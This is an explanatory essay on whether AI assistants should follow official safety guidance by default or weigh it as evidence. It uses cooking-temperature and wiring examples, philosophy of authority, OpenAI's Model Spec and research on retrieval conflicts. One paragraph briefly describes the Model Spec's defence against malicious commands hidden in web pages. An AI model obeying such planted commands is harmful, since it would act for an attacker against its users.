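# When AI assistants should defer to official safety guidance over general knowledge

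## What official guidance is, and how an assistant comes to know it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can reply sensibly to almost any message. People ask them household safety questions, such as how hot to cook chicken, what to do when a child swallows detergent, or how to wire a socket. Public bodies have already published answers to most of these. The model has usually also learned an answer from the rest of its training text, and the two can differ, so the company that builds the assistant needs a policy on how far the assistant should defer to the official answer.

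### One question about chicken

Suppose a cook takes a chicken breast out of the oven, reads 150°F (about 66°C) on the thermometer and asks an assistant whether the chicken is safe to eat.

In the United States the official answer is no. *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature*, the federal government's chart for home cooks, lists 165°F (74°C) for all poultry, including any stuffing. The chart lists 145°F and a three-minute rest for a beef steak but gives no time for chicken, so an assistant that follows it will tell the cook to cook the breast longer.

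In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, whether the breast passes depends on how long the meat has been that hot. *Cooking your food* (2017), the Food Standards Agency's advice to households, recommends 70°C in the middle for two minutes or one of several alternatives, such as 65°C for ten minutes. The breast therefore passes if its centre has stayed at 150°F for ten minutes. In Scotland it fails again, because Food Standards Scotland's *Cooking food* recommends at least 75°C in the thickest part.

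An assistant could also skip the household advice and answer from food science. Heat takes time to kill bacteria, and the hotter the meat, the less time it takes. RiverStone Health's *Time and Temperature Tables for Cooking Poultry*, a handout from a health agency in Billings, Montana, lists holding times of 2.7 to 3.5 minutes for chicken at 150°F, depending on how fatty the meat is, which is long enough to kill all but about one in ten million *Salmonella*. On this basis, "yes, if it has been at 150°F for four minutes" is a good answer. RiverStone adapted its figures from tables by the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat plants. The same agency's *Let's Talk Turkey* tells Thanksgiving cooks to get the bird to 165°F in three separate places.

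The assistant could instead leave the question open and give the number for the department's Meat and Poultry Hotline, which food safety experts answer on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern Time.

Each of these replies is backed by a public body. They differ partly because the agencies were writing for different readers. A meat plant has calibrated probes and keeps records, while a home cook has a cheap thermometer and may have put it in the wrong place. A federal advisory committee, NACMCF (2006), considered whether consumer advice should therefore include a safety margin, which is a gap between what is recommended and the minimum that would usually be safe.

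### Kinds of official guidance, by legal force

"Official guidance" here covers any safety rule, code, recommendation or advice that a public body issues or adopts. Guidance that the law requires people to follow is a binding rule, and all other guidance is advice, however firmly an agency words it.

American poultry regulation combines binding rules with advice. Federal regulations require plants that sell ready-to-eat poultry to cut *Salmonella* ten-million-fold or show that an alternative treatment is as safe, but they leave the method open. The agency publishes a long guideline of cooking times and temperatures, and FSIS (2021) states in its preface that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law". A plant may cook another way if it can prove that the method works. The guideline still has some practical weight, since plants that relied on an older version had until 14 December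 2022 to switch to the new one or find other scientific support. The 165°F chart for home cooks is a separate document and is purely advice.

The same numbers can also move between categories. In the 1970s and 1980s the agency wrote exact cooking times for roast beef into its regulations. In the 1990s it replaced them with a performance target and moved the old figures into the guideline, where they became one accepted way of complying with the law. Figures can also move from guidance into regulation. The Texas Administrative Code's *Time-Temperature Combinations for Poultry Products to Achieve Lethality*, a table written for a state regulation, reuses FSIS's figures. Its 3.7 to 4.9 minutes for poultry at 150°F follow the agency's times for turkey, which needs longer than chicken at that temperature. An assistant that has learned only "150°F, about four minutes" cannot tell whether it is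 repeating a law, a suggestion to factories or a county handout.

Two more kinds of guidance matter for household questions. A model code is a technical standard that a private body writes. It becomes law only where a government adopts it, and most wiring rules begin as model codes. A live service is a phone line or chat where trained staff deal with individual cases. The table gives an American and a British example of each kind.

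| Kind | Example | Who writes or runs it | Does it bind a householder? | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Federal poultry cooking standard (US) | FSIS | No, it binds meat plants | Only through formal rulemaking |
| Regulation | Building Regulations, Part P (England) | Government ministers | Yes, for electrical work in the home | Irregularly |
| Model code | National Electrical Code (US) | National Fire Protection Association, a private body | Only where a state or locality has adopted it | Every three years |
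| Model code | BS 7671 wiring standard (UK) | Institution of Engineering and Technology, with the British Standards Institution | Not by itself, though official building guidance points to it | A new edition or amendment every few years |
| Agency advice | *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature* (US) | Federal government | No | No fixed schedule |
| Agency advice | *Cooking your food* (UK) | Food Standards Agency | No | No fixed schedule |
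| Live service | Poison Help line (US) | Regional poison centers | No | Staff judge each case as it comes |
| Live service | NHS 111 (Great Britain) | National Health Service | No | Staff judge each case as it comes |

For a person at home, then, the law governs much electrical work but almost no cooking. An assistant that writes "you must cook chicken to 165°F" overstates the guidance's legal force, and one that describes the local wiring code as "recommended" may lead someone to do illegal work.

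### The model's own knowledge and retrieved text

Official guidance can reach an assistant's answer by two routes. One is the model's own knowledge, meaning whatever it can produce from training alone. Researchers call this "parametric knowledge", after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other is retrieval, where software fetches a document when the person asks and adds it to the model's input.

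The model's own knowledge excludes anything published after its training ends, until the developer trains it again. It also mixes sources, because training text comes largely from the web, where an agency's page appears among recipes, forum arguments and out-of-date copies of that page. FSIS published versions of its cooking guideline in 1999, 2017 and 2021, and revised it partly because plants had misread the first version. A model does not store these texts separately with their dates. When asked for a figure, it gives the one its training made most likely, and it often cannot reliably identify the source.

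Copies of official guidance can also omit the conditions under which it holds. According to FSIS, the times in its poultry tables hold only if the meat warms up quickly enough and, for most ovens, only if the air is humid enough, since *Salmonella* on a surface that dries out early can become harder to kill. The RiverStone Health handout reproduces the times but leaves out those conditions. The omission matters little for chicken sealed in a bag and heated in a water bath, because FSIS waives the humidity condition for sealed bags, but it matters more for a chicken breast in a dry oven. A model that learned from the handout could confidently give the same time for both.

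The usual form of retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is a convenient example because its builders have published so much about it. The Government Digital Service launched it for users of the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, 2026). The steps below draw on the team's account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026), and on a public record of the 2025 test version, *DSIT* (Government Digital Service).

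1. **Prepare a library.** The team starts with more than 700,000 pages, filters out those likely to hold personal data or otherwise unsuitable, and keeps about 100,000. Software splits these along their headings into roughly 700,000 short passages. It then converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things end up with similar numbers.
2. **Search it.** When a question arrives, the software converts that into numbers too and finds the passages nearest to it. "Is my chicken done?" can match a section on cooking temperatures without sharing a word with it. A further ranking step pushes more current and more relevant types of page up the list.
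3. **Hand over the passages.** The model receives the question together with the best passages, each with its page description and the headings above it. It also receives an instruction to answer only from this material and to ignore what it learned in training.
4. **Write and check.** The model writes an answer with links to the pages it used. Another model then screens the draft before the user sees it.

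Tying an answer to identified text in this way is called grounding. Its most obvious benefit is that it can help keep answers current. Whenever an editor publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK's publishing system sends the new version to the search index, so a revised cooking temperature could show up in answers without anyone retraining the model. The links also let a doubtful user open the page and read the rest of it.

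Grounding has limits, and the builders are fairly open about them. A model told to ignore its training can still draw on it. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) warns app users that AI tools sometimes "confidently provide false information" and advises them to double-check answers. The search can miss the right passage, or there may not be one. When that happens, the Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one. The library also lacks some official guidance. Food Standards Scotland publishes its 75°C advice on its own site, not on GOV.UK, so someone in Glasgow who asks about chicken could well get the figure for England.

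General-purpose assistants can also search, but usually across the open web, where the results may include an agency's page or a barbecue blog. An answer based on either is equally grounded in a retrieved source, so retrieval reliably produces official guidance only if someone has decided which sources count as official.

### Degrees of deference

Deferring to official guidance can mean several things, and arguments about whether assistants should do it tend to slide between them.

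The weakest version of deference is to mention the guidance. The assistant tells the cook that the US figure is 165°F, explains that a few minutes at 150°F is just as effective, and lets the cook decide. A stronger version is to give the official answer unless a stated exception applies. The assistant tells the cook to put the food back until it reaches 165°F, but it might make an exception for someone using a water bath who has logged the temperature and time.

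The assistant can go further and treat the guidance as replacing its own judgement. It passes on the official answer even when the model's own knowledge contradicts it, and makes no exceptions of its own. GOV.UK Chat and its American counterpart, America.gov, both aim at something like this. The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, and Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, quotes the site's promise that every answer comes from official government websites, with links to the originals. A tool built this way is only as reliable as the agencies it draws on. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, noted that its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who on launch day praised AI as a way for patients to escape "medical tyranny".

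In a referral, the assistant instead defers to a person or service and leaves the question unsettled. It sends the cook to the hotline, or the parent of the child with the detergent to a poison center. In practice, assistants often combine referral with answering. When Scribner's outlet, Axios, asked America.gov how to invest in a child's future, one of the site's own suggested questions, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described some things families typically do.

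Three positions on what an assistant should do run through the debate:

- **Following by default:** the assistant should give the official answer unless one of a limited set of stated exceptions applies.
- **Weighing as evidence:** the assistant should count the official answer as one strong piece of evidence among others, and give whatever answer the whole body of evidence best supports.
- **Referral:** on some questions the assistant should send the person to a human or official service instead of settling the matter in the chat.

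## The case for following official guidance by default

Whether to follow official guidance by default depends on the older question of when a person should let someone else's judgement replace their own. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz answered it for laws and orders in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended his answer to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Both wrote about people, but most of the argument also applies to an assistant whose own figure differs from an agency's.

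### Replacing one's own reasons

On Raz's account, an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons rather than adding to them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver who comes to a red light while in a hurry. If the driver treated the light as one reason among several, she might drive through it on an empty road because she is late. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the light is red. She still knows she is late, but that no longer counts towards her decision. Philosophers call a reason that displaces others in this way "preemptive".

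Raz justifies giving an authority that much say with his "normal justification thesis", which Keren quotes in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. A person should normally accept an authority if following its directives would help them act on the reasons they already have better than working things out alone would. Raz later modified parts of the account and defended it against critics in *The Problem of Authority*. A cook already has reasons not to make the family ill and not to serve dry chicken. By Raz's test, the cook should defer to the 165°F chart if deferring serves those two aims better than judging each chicken without it would.

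Zagzebski makes the parallel claim about belief. On this view, as Baril explains in a review of *Epistemic Authority*, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for believing or doubting it, and would do so whatever the authority believed. Zagzebski even counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. A cook who reads 150°F on a good probe accepts the reading instead of averaging it with a hunch about how hot the meat feels. An assistant that follows official guidance by default treats it in much the same way, apart from stated exceptions.

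### What overriding a better source costs

Raz's argument for full replacement is arithmetic. Suppose an assistant gets 100 yes-or-no safety questions. The official guidance is right on 90 and the model's own knowledge on 80, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 72 questions and both wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the guidance is right on 18 and the model on 8, so the assistant's score depends on which it follows when they disagree.

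| What the assistant does when the two disagree | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the official answer | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Overrides the guidance half the time, at random | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Always overrides the guidance | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Declines to answer | 72 | 2 | 26 |

If the assistant overrides the guidance at random, its score can only fall from the guidance's 90 towards the model's 80. In general, if the guidance is right a share *g* of the time and the model a share *m*, an assistant that overrides a random fraction *f* of the disagreements is right a share *g* − *f*(*g* − *m*) of the time. If the guidance and the model tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, but the formula still holds.

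People find this hard to act on. Lackey recounts experiments cited by Zagzebski in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the other 25%. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by guessing green on about 75% of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

The accuracy lost by overriding depends on the gap between *g* and *m*. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey with the same title as Zagzebski's book, remarks that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. Overriding would then lower accuracy by at most two answers in a hundred. The arithmetic also assumes that the assistant cannot tell which disagreements it will win. If it always could, it would score 98, and the case for weighing guidance as evidence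 depends on how close it can get to that score.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann reaches a similar conclusion without relying on track records. An expert has usually considered whatever evidence a layperson has. If the layperson adjusts the expert's verdict for that evidence, they count the evidence twice or give it a weight that the expert had good reason to reject.

For example, FSIS tells home cooks to cook chicken breast to 165°F, although its own tables also allow four minutes at 150°F. The agency had those tables when it gave that advice, so an assistant that cites them to overrule it is not adding information the agency lacked.

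Grundmann attaches three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is speaking outside their field, or that the same evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. These conditions do not always hold for household guidance. A cook who has logged time and temperature has evidence that the agency lacked when it wrote its chart. There is also no single right way to weigh dry chicken against a small risk of illness, which may be partly why competent agencies in the United States, England and Scotland recommend different figures. The argument for following guidance by default therefore implies some exceptions.

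Keren thinks the arithmetic proves less about belief than Zagzebski supposes. Raz's example was a decision about whether to sell shares, where failing to decide amounts to not selling, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. In the table's last row, the assistant suspends judgement on all 26 disagreements, which cuts its wrong answers from 10 to 2 but loses 18 answers that the guidance would have got right. For an assistant, suspending judgement usually means referring the user to someone else. That is a good trade if a wrong answer could kill someone and a poison center can be reached, but a poor one for the cook, who will eat the chicken or put it back in the oven whatever the assistant does.

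Keren adds that Raz's argument works only if neither kind of mistake is much worse than the other. With chicken, one kind is much worse, since undercooked meat can put someone in hospital and overcooked meat is merely dry. This strengthens the case for deference where official guidance includes a safety margin, because most of its mistakes will be the less harmful kind, but weakens it where the model is more cautious than the guidance.

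### What the assistant cannot see

An assistant may know as much food science as a food safety agency and still be in a worse position to apply it. It does not know whether the meat thermometer touched bone or whether one of the diners is pregnant. If a user asks about an electrical socket, it cannot see the fuse box. Official agencies cannot see these things either, but they write their advice for readers whose circumstances they don't know. A figure the assistant gives from general knowledge may be correct only under conditions that nobody in the conversation has checked.

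Health questions give some idea of how often this goes wrong. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested the public versions of four chatbots on 222 questions of the sort that patients type into search engines, such as what to do for a constipated child. The chatbots received no instruction to consult any official source. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written which answer compared the 888 responses with what a board-certified doctor would write. They rated 21.6% of Claude's responses problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. Some of these were unsafe, meaning that they could harm a patient who acted on them, including 5% of all Claude's responses and about 13% of both GPT-4o's and Llama's.

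The most common fault was failing to ask for a critical fact. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby without asking the baby's age, although infants under six months should not have water. Asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, it did not check whether the object might be a button battery, which doctors need to remove urgently. A page of official guidance can't ask questions either, but it can include the age limit next to the advice, and an assistant that follows the page closely will pass the limit on.

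The team collected nearly all the responses in late 2024, and developers have since released far more capable systems, so the percentages don't show how often current assistants err. Only one physician rated each question. The study also had no comparison group of answers to the same 222 questions drawn from official guidance or written by doctors. The results show that chatbots made dangerous mistakes without official guidance, but not how many of those mistakes it would have prevented.

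Even a low error rate matters when millions of people are asking. Draelos and colleagues estimate that 43 million Americans a month ask chatbots medical questions, and calculate that a 5% rate would mean more than two million unsafe responses. The figure is rough, and probably too high for medical questions in general, because the team deliberately picked requests for advice as the riskiest kind. Still, a model can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks, so it can misinform many more people than a doctor with the same mistaken belief.

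An agency's mistake spreads too, and would spread further if every assistant followed the agency, but it is at least easier to find. An official figure is on a public page where outside experts can challenge it, and one correction reaches every assistant that retrieves the page. Chatbots' mistakes are more scattered. In the 2025 study, the four chatbots mostly failed on different questions, and there were only nine questions that all four failed.

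Agencies are also accountable for their guidance. Legislators, courts and journalists can press them to explain a number, whereas no one approves the temperature that a model produces from memory. Draelos and colleagues add that training text is bound to contain more outdated medical information than the newest, so a model may favour advice that the profession has dropped. Official review deserves more weight for some documents than for others, since much household advice has no fixed review date and agencies have sometimes had to reverse themselves.

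### Bad authorities

If the official answer replaces every other reason, a person seems to have no grounds left for rejecting it when it is absurd. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and replies that the patient should stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can reach that conclusion only by comparing the order with what she already knows about pills, and that this is weighing evidence, which replacement was supposed to rule out. A patient who still regarded the doctor as an authority would have to take the pills. Replacement also doesn't help someone whose two authorities disagree.

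Lackey also uses the arithmetic against Raz. Always following the authority scores 90 in the example above, but following it except when one knows it is wrong would score higher. People also don't have to set their own reasons aside to always follow an authority. They could keep all of those reasons, always give the authority's view more weight, and reach the same answers. Lackey concludes that we should treat experts as advisers and weigh what they say with our other evidence.

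Grundmann defends a narrower kind of replacement, in which the expert's word replaces only reasons from the expert's own field. According to Jäger, this leaves grounds to doubt the expert when other authorities disagree, the claim contains a logical mistake, or it conflicts with what another discipline has established. For example, an assistant can distrust a page that converts 165°F to 47°C without its own view of microbiology, because the error is in the arithmetic.

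Grundmann accepts that laypeople will then have to believe some expert claims that strike them as plainly false. He does not consider this a serious drawback, because true claims often look false to people without training. A student in a first logic course may be sure that an argument is invalid when the instructor correctly says it is valid. Similarly, when a model produces a figure that contradicts the agency's, the model's high confidence alone is weak evidence that the agency has made a mistake.

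Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, also challenges these modified versions, using the case of experts who prey on people who defer to them. A public body could similarly abuse people's deference if its leaders put politics ahead of evidence. An assistant that had set aside its own medical knowledge might not recognise the bad advice by its content, though it could still notice that medical societies and other countries' agencies disagreed.

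Noticing such things requires some way to tell good authorities from bad. Placani (2021) argues that Raz's theory needs people to be able to know which authorities are legitimate, and doubts that they can. A developer can judge this better than a cook at the stove, because it can compare agencies' records in advance and decide which to trust on which subjects. But it still has to find that the agency is a good authority, not just a better one than the model. In Keren's example, Al knows nothing about a subject and Sue, a student, is wrong slightly less often than he is, but Al's ignorance does not justify believing Sue.

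Much of this dispute is about whether a default with exceptions is just a form of weighing. Lackey is probably right that it is for a person thinking something through. For software, the two differ in practice because a developer can write down the exceptions, test whether the assistant keeps to them and publish the list. That is much harder to do with an overall judgement that the model forms afresh in every chat. However, a fixed list will miss cases the developer did not foresee.

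An assistant that defers to official guidance can also explain the reasons behind it. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks Matilda should not flatly assert it, because she has not seen the test results and cannot answer the patient's questions. An assistant is in the same position if it can say only that the government recommends 165°F.

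Jäger had raised a related problem in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), arguing that replacing a person's own reasons with the authority's judgment gives especially odd results when she already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. It is hard to see why she should have to give up her reasons because the authority agrees with her. The assistant can give the official figure and use its knowledge of food science to explain it.

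### Binding rules and the legal minimum

People can have reasons to follow a binding rule besides its accuracy. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a reason to do so that they would not otherwise have had. Keren points out that an authority on matters of fact can only pass on good reasons that already existed. The 165°F chart does not make chicken at 150°F any more dangerous, but a government that adopts a wiring code makes some electrically sound connections illegal.

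An assistant with a good technical objection to a wiring rule should therefore still tell the householder to comply. It can mention the objection, but the householder would have to live with the illegal work. This part of the case holds even if the agency's technical judgment is no better than the model's. Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), argues that the benefit of following someone's directives is the wrong kind of reason for giving that person authority. If he is right, an agency's expertise is a reason to take its advice, but the duty to obey its rules must have another source.

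In negligence law, which decides when a careless person must pay for harm, meeting a regulatory standard is generally only the minimum. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, compliance with a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". Section 16 of the *Restatement (Third)* keeps this principle and treats compliance as evidence of care, but not proof. It also protects anyone who left out a precaution that would have broken the law. Restatements do not bind courts, but American judges often follow them, and some states have passed statutes that give compliance more weight.

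English law is similar. In *Bux v Slough Metals* (1973), a foundry had supplied the goggles that safety regulations required, but a worker was not wearing his when molten metal injured him. The Court of Appeal held that the employer's ordinary duty of care also required it to press him to wear them.

The legal rule suggests a sensible limit on deference, which is to treat official guidance as a minimum. An assistant that follows the guidance by default should be slow to say that a lesser precaution is enough, and much more willing to suggest extra precautions, provided they really are safer. Ten extra minutes in the oven meet that condition, but adding a home remedy to the official advice for swallowed detergent does not. If someone writes that a socket is warm and smells of burning, but that an electrician certified the wiring last year, the assistant should not use the certificate to reassure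 them. It should tell them to stop using the socket, switch off the circuit if they can do so safely, and call an electrician.

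## The case for weighing official guidance as evidence

The main alternative to following official guidance by default is to treat it as strong evidence and weigh it alongside everything else the assistant knows. Agencies employ specialists and collect data that few others have, so the assistant will usually give the agency's answer. But if the rest of the evidence is strong enough, it should give a different one. Lackey's view that experts are advisers leads to roughly this position when applied to software.

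In the example of the cook whose chicken is at 150°F, an assistant that weighs the evidence would consider the 165°F chart, the holding times in FSIS's tables, and anything the cook has said about the thermometer and the time. If the cook has said nothing about either, the assistant should clearly go by the chart. If the breast has sat in a water bath at 150°F for an hour after warming through, the assistant can tell the cook to eat it. An assistant that follows official guidance by default would give the same answer if its developer had listed water baths as an exception, so the two approaches differ in cases that nobody listed.

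### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its default for factual questions is close to weighing official guidance as evidence. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. The model should give each serious view space according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is.

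The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a separate rule for legal, medical and financial questions, headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules that a company building on OpenAI's models can override. The rule is meant to have the model help people understand their situation without giving a definitive answer. It would cover the question about the child who swallowed detergent but not the one about the chicken.

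Neither passage makes a public agency's answer final. An agency is presumably a reliable source, but so is a good microbiology journal. A model that followed the instruction literally could therefore give the cook either the 165°F figure or the holding times.

Under OpenAI's rules on retrieved text, its general-purpose assistant should also weigh official guidance as evidence. By default, instructions inside web pages and search results have no authority over the model. The rule is mainly meant to guard against malicious commands hidden in websites, but it also means the model should treat a page telling readers to cook chicken to 165°F as information rather than an order. A developer can change this. A company building something like GOV.UK Chat on an OpenAI model could instruct it to answer only from official pages, and the model should then comply, because a developer's instructions outrank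 the default on factual questions.

OpenAI has revised the document twice since the summer of 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* for the 18 August revision list small edits and new material on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but mention no change to either passage. In October, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version kept the default of answering objectively, according to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The document describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company concedes that they do not fully do so yet.

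### How sure the assistant should be

A short calculation can define "strong enough" evidence. Suppose the official answer and the model's own answer differ and exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Let *h* be the harm from departing from the guidance when it is right, and *c* the harm from following it when it is wrong.

Departing then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*h*, and following has an expected cost of *pc*. Departing is the better choice when

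(1 − *p*)*h* < *pc*, which rearranges to *p* > *h*/(*h* + *c*).

In the chicken example, *h* is food poisoning and *c* is a dry dinner. If food poisoning is a thousand times as bad, then *h* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, and the assistant should depart from the guidance only when it is more than 99.9% sure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it only needs to be more than 50% sure.

| Disagreement | *h* | *c* | Depart if *p* exceeds |
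|---|---|---|---|
| The model thinks a lower cooking temperature is enough | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |
| The same, but departing wrongly is only ten times as bad | 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Either answer would do equal harm if wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The model thinks the official precaution is too weak, and a stronger one costs little | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The bottom row supports the same conclusion as negligence law. When the certified socket smells of burning, even a 1% chance of fire justifies the extra warning. This reasoning applies only when the extra precaution is a small burden, so it doesn't justify advising people to evacuate the house over every warm plug.

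The rule also shows why a more accurate assistant can be more dangerous. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the guidance and the model disagreed on 26, with the guidance right on 18 and the model right on 8. Suppose the model learns to recognize some of the cases where it is right. The assistant overrides the guidance five times and is right on four of them, which raises its score from 90 to 93. That is a clear improvement if all mistakes are equally harmful. In the chicken example, however, the total harm from the disagreements rises from 8 dry dinners to the equivalent of 1,004, because the assistant overrode the guidance when the model was only 80% likely to be right.

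The same arithmetic applies to referral. If nothing is known about a particular disagreement except that track record, *p* is 8/26, or about 0.31. When both mistakes are grave, say *h* = *c* = 1,000, following the guidance has an expected loss of about 308, so a phone call to someone who will get it right is worth making if the trouble it takes is less than that on the same scale. For the chicken, the expected loss from following the guidance is about a third of a dry dinner, and hardly anyone would call a hotline to avoid that.

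The formula doesn't set *h* and *c*. They are judgements about what matters, and the cook has at least as much right to make them as the assistant does. An assistant can ask whether anyone at the table is pregnant and raise *h* if so, which a national chart can't do. This is probably the best practical argument for weighing. But an assistant could also decide that the cook would rather have juicy chicken and quietly lower *h*. It should ask the cook instead, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism, according to a passage from OpenAI's October text that Mowshowitz quotes.

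### Where the probability comes from

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, work out what *p* must depend on. They study retrieval-augmented generation in cases where the retrieved text (the "context") conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Their opening example is the search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because it had faithfully repeated a joke from a forum thread.

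By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that the context is right and the model wrong are

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the context is right ÷ probability of the evidence if the model is right).

Pham and Tran write this with logarithms, so that the prior and the evidence add instead of multiplying. The prior is how often the context is right, compared with the model, when the two conflict in this setting. It will be high for an agency's current pages and low for a forum. The evidence is anything more likely if one side is right than if the other is, such as a page whose Fahrenheit and Celsius figures don't match.

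In the 100-question example, the prior odds are 18 to 8 in favour of the guidance, or 2.25 to 1. To make the odds even, the assistant needs evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if the model is right as it would be if the guidance is right. To clear the chicken threshold, it needs evidence 2,250 times as likely. Most of the model's information about *Salmonella* can't provide that, because of the double-counting Grundmann warned about. The cook's own temperature log could, as could a correction that another agency published last week.

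### Why a fixed rule falls short

Most existing systems settle such conflicts with a rule that their designers chose in advance, such as "trust the context" or "trust the model's memory". Pham and Tran prove that any rule of this kind has a built-in weakness. They score a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of contexts that are right. A fixed rule behaves the same way whatever π is, so its average score is

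*S*(π) = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts).

That is a straight line when plotted against π. In experiments with one model, methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 points out of 100 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's memory, scored 40 when the context was right and −8 when it was wrong. The table compares it with a hypothetical method that follows the context and scores 70 and −60.

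| Share of contexts that are right | Context-follower | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −27.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 16 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 28 |
| 95% | 63.5 | 37.6 |

The lines cross at about 63%. A designer who knows π can use Astute RAG below that point and follow the context above it, which does at least as well as either rule at every value of π. With many possible rules, each giving a straight line, the best attainable score at each π is the highest line there. These scores form a convex curve, one that bends upwards, and a fixed rule reaches it only where that rule is the best one.

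This is a weaker argument against deference than it first appears. When nearly every context is correct, following the context is already the best rule, and Pham and Tran's own system has no advantage over it. If a food safety agency's pages are right 95% of the time, the theorem gives a developer no reason to stop following them, though it is a reason to check that figure and to expect a lower one for some agencies and topics.

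The proof also assumes that settings differ only in how many contexts are wrong, and that the kind of error is the same. That may not be true of agencies and the open web. An agency's typical error is probably outdated advice or advice that lost a condition when it was copied, which might be harder for a model to detect than a joke about glue.

### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't help

If no fixed rule works everywhere, one option is to vary the weight given to retrieved text according to how much it disagrees with the model's own knowledge. AdaCAD, a method published in 2025, does this. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words. AdaCAD compares those probabilities with and without the retrieved text, and the more they differ, the more it shifts the answer towards the text.

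The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of difference, is symmetric, so its value is the same whether the text is right and the model wrong or the reverse. As a loose analogy, if an agency lists 165°F for chicken and the model's estimate was 150°F, the gap is 15 degrees whichever is correct. A large gap suggests that the two sources conflict, but the assistant still has to work out which one to believe.

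Symmetry alone doesn't prove that the gap is useless in practice, since an absurdly large gap might, for example, suggest a misprint. So Pham and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark they built to change the context while holding the question and the model's knowledge fixed.

GRACE uses general-knowledge questions whose answers are in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. It pairs each question with four contexts. The first contains the correct links, the second is missing a link that the answer depends on, the third replaces the correct links with copies that lead to a wrong answer, and the fourth contains both the correct links and the wrong copies. Because the question stays the same, so does the answer the model would give from memory, and any difference in score must come from the context.

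They ran thirteen methods on 2,700 of these records with two freely available models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, though four of the methods would run only on Llama. No method did well on both right and wrong contexts. AdaCAD's push was stronger on average when the context was wrong than when it was right, so the divergence did detect conflicts. But among wrong contexts, the push averaged 0.375 when Llama's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

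The damage is clearest on the 267 records where the context was wrong and Llama would have answered correctly without it. A plain reader, meaning the same model given the question and the context, was wrong on 19.9% of them, while AdaCAD was wrong on 69.7%. The plain reader was right on only 12% and declined to answer most of the rest. AdaCAD mainly turned those refusals into confident repetitions of the false context. When the context was right, repeating it gave AdaCAD the best score of any method on Llama, 66.8 against the plain reader's 55.7.

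### Building a system that weighs

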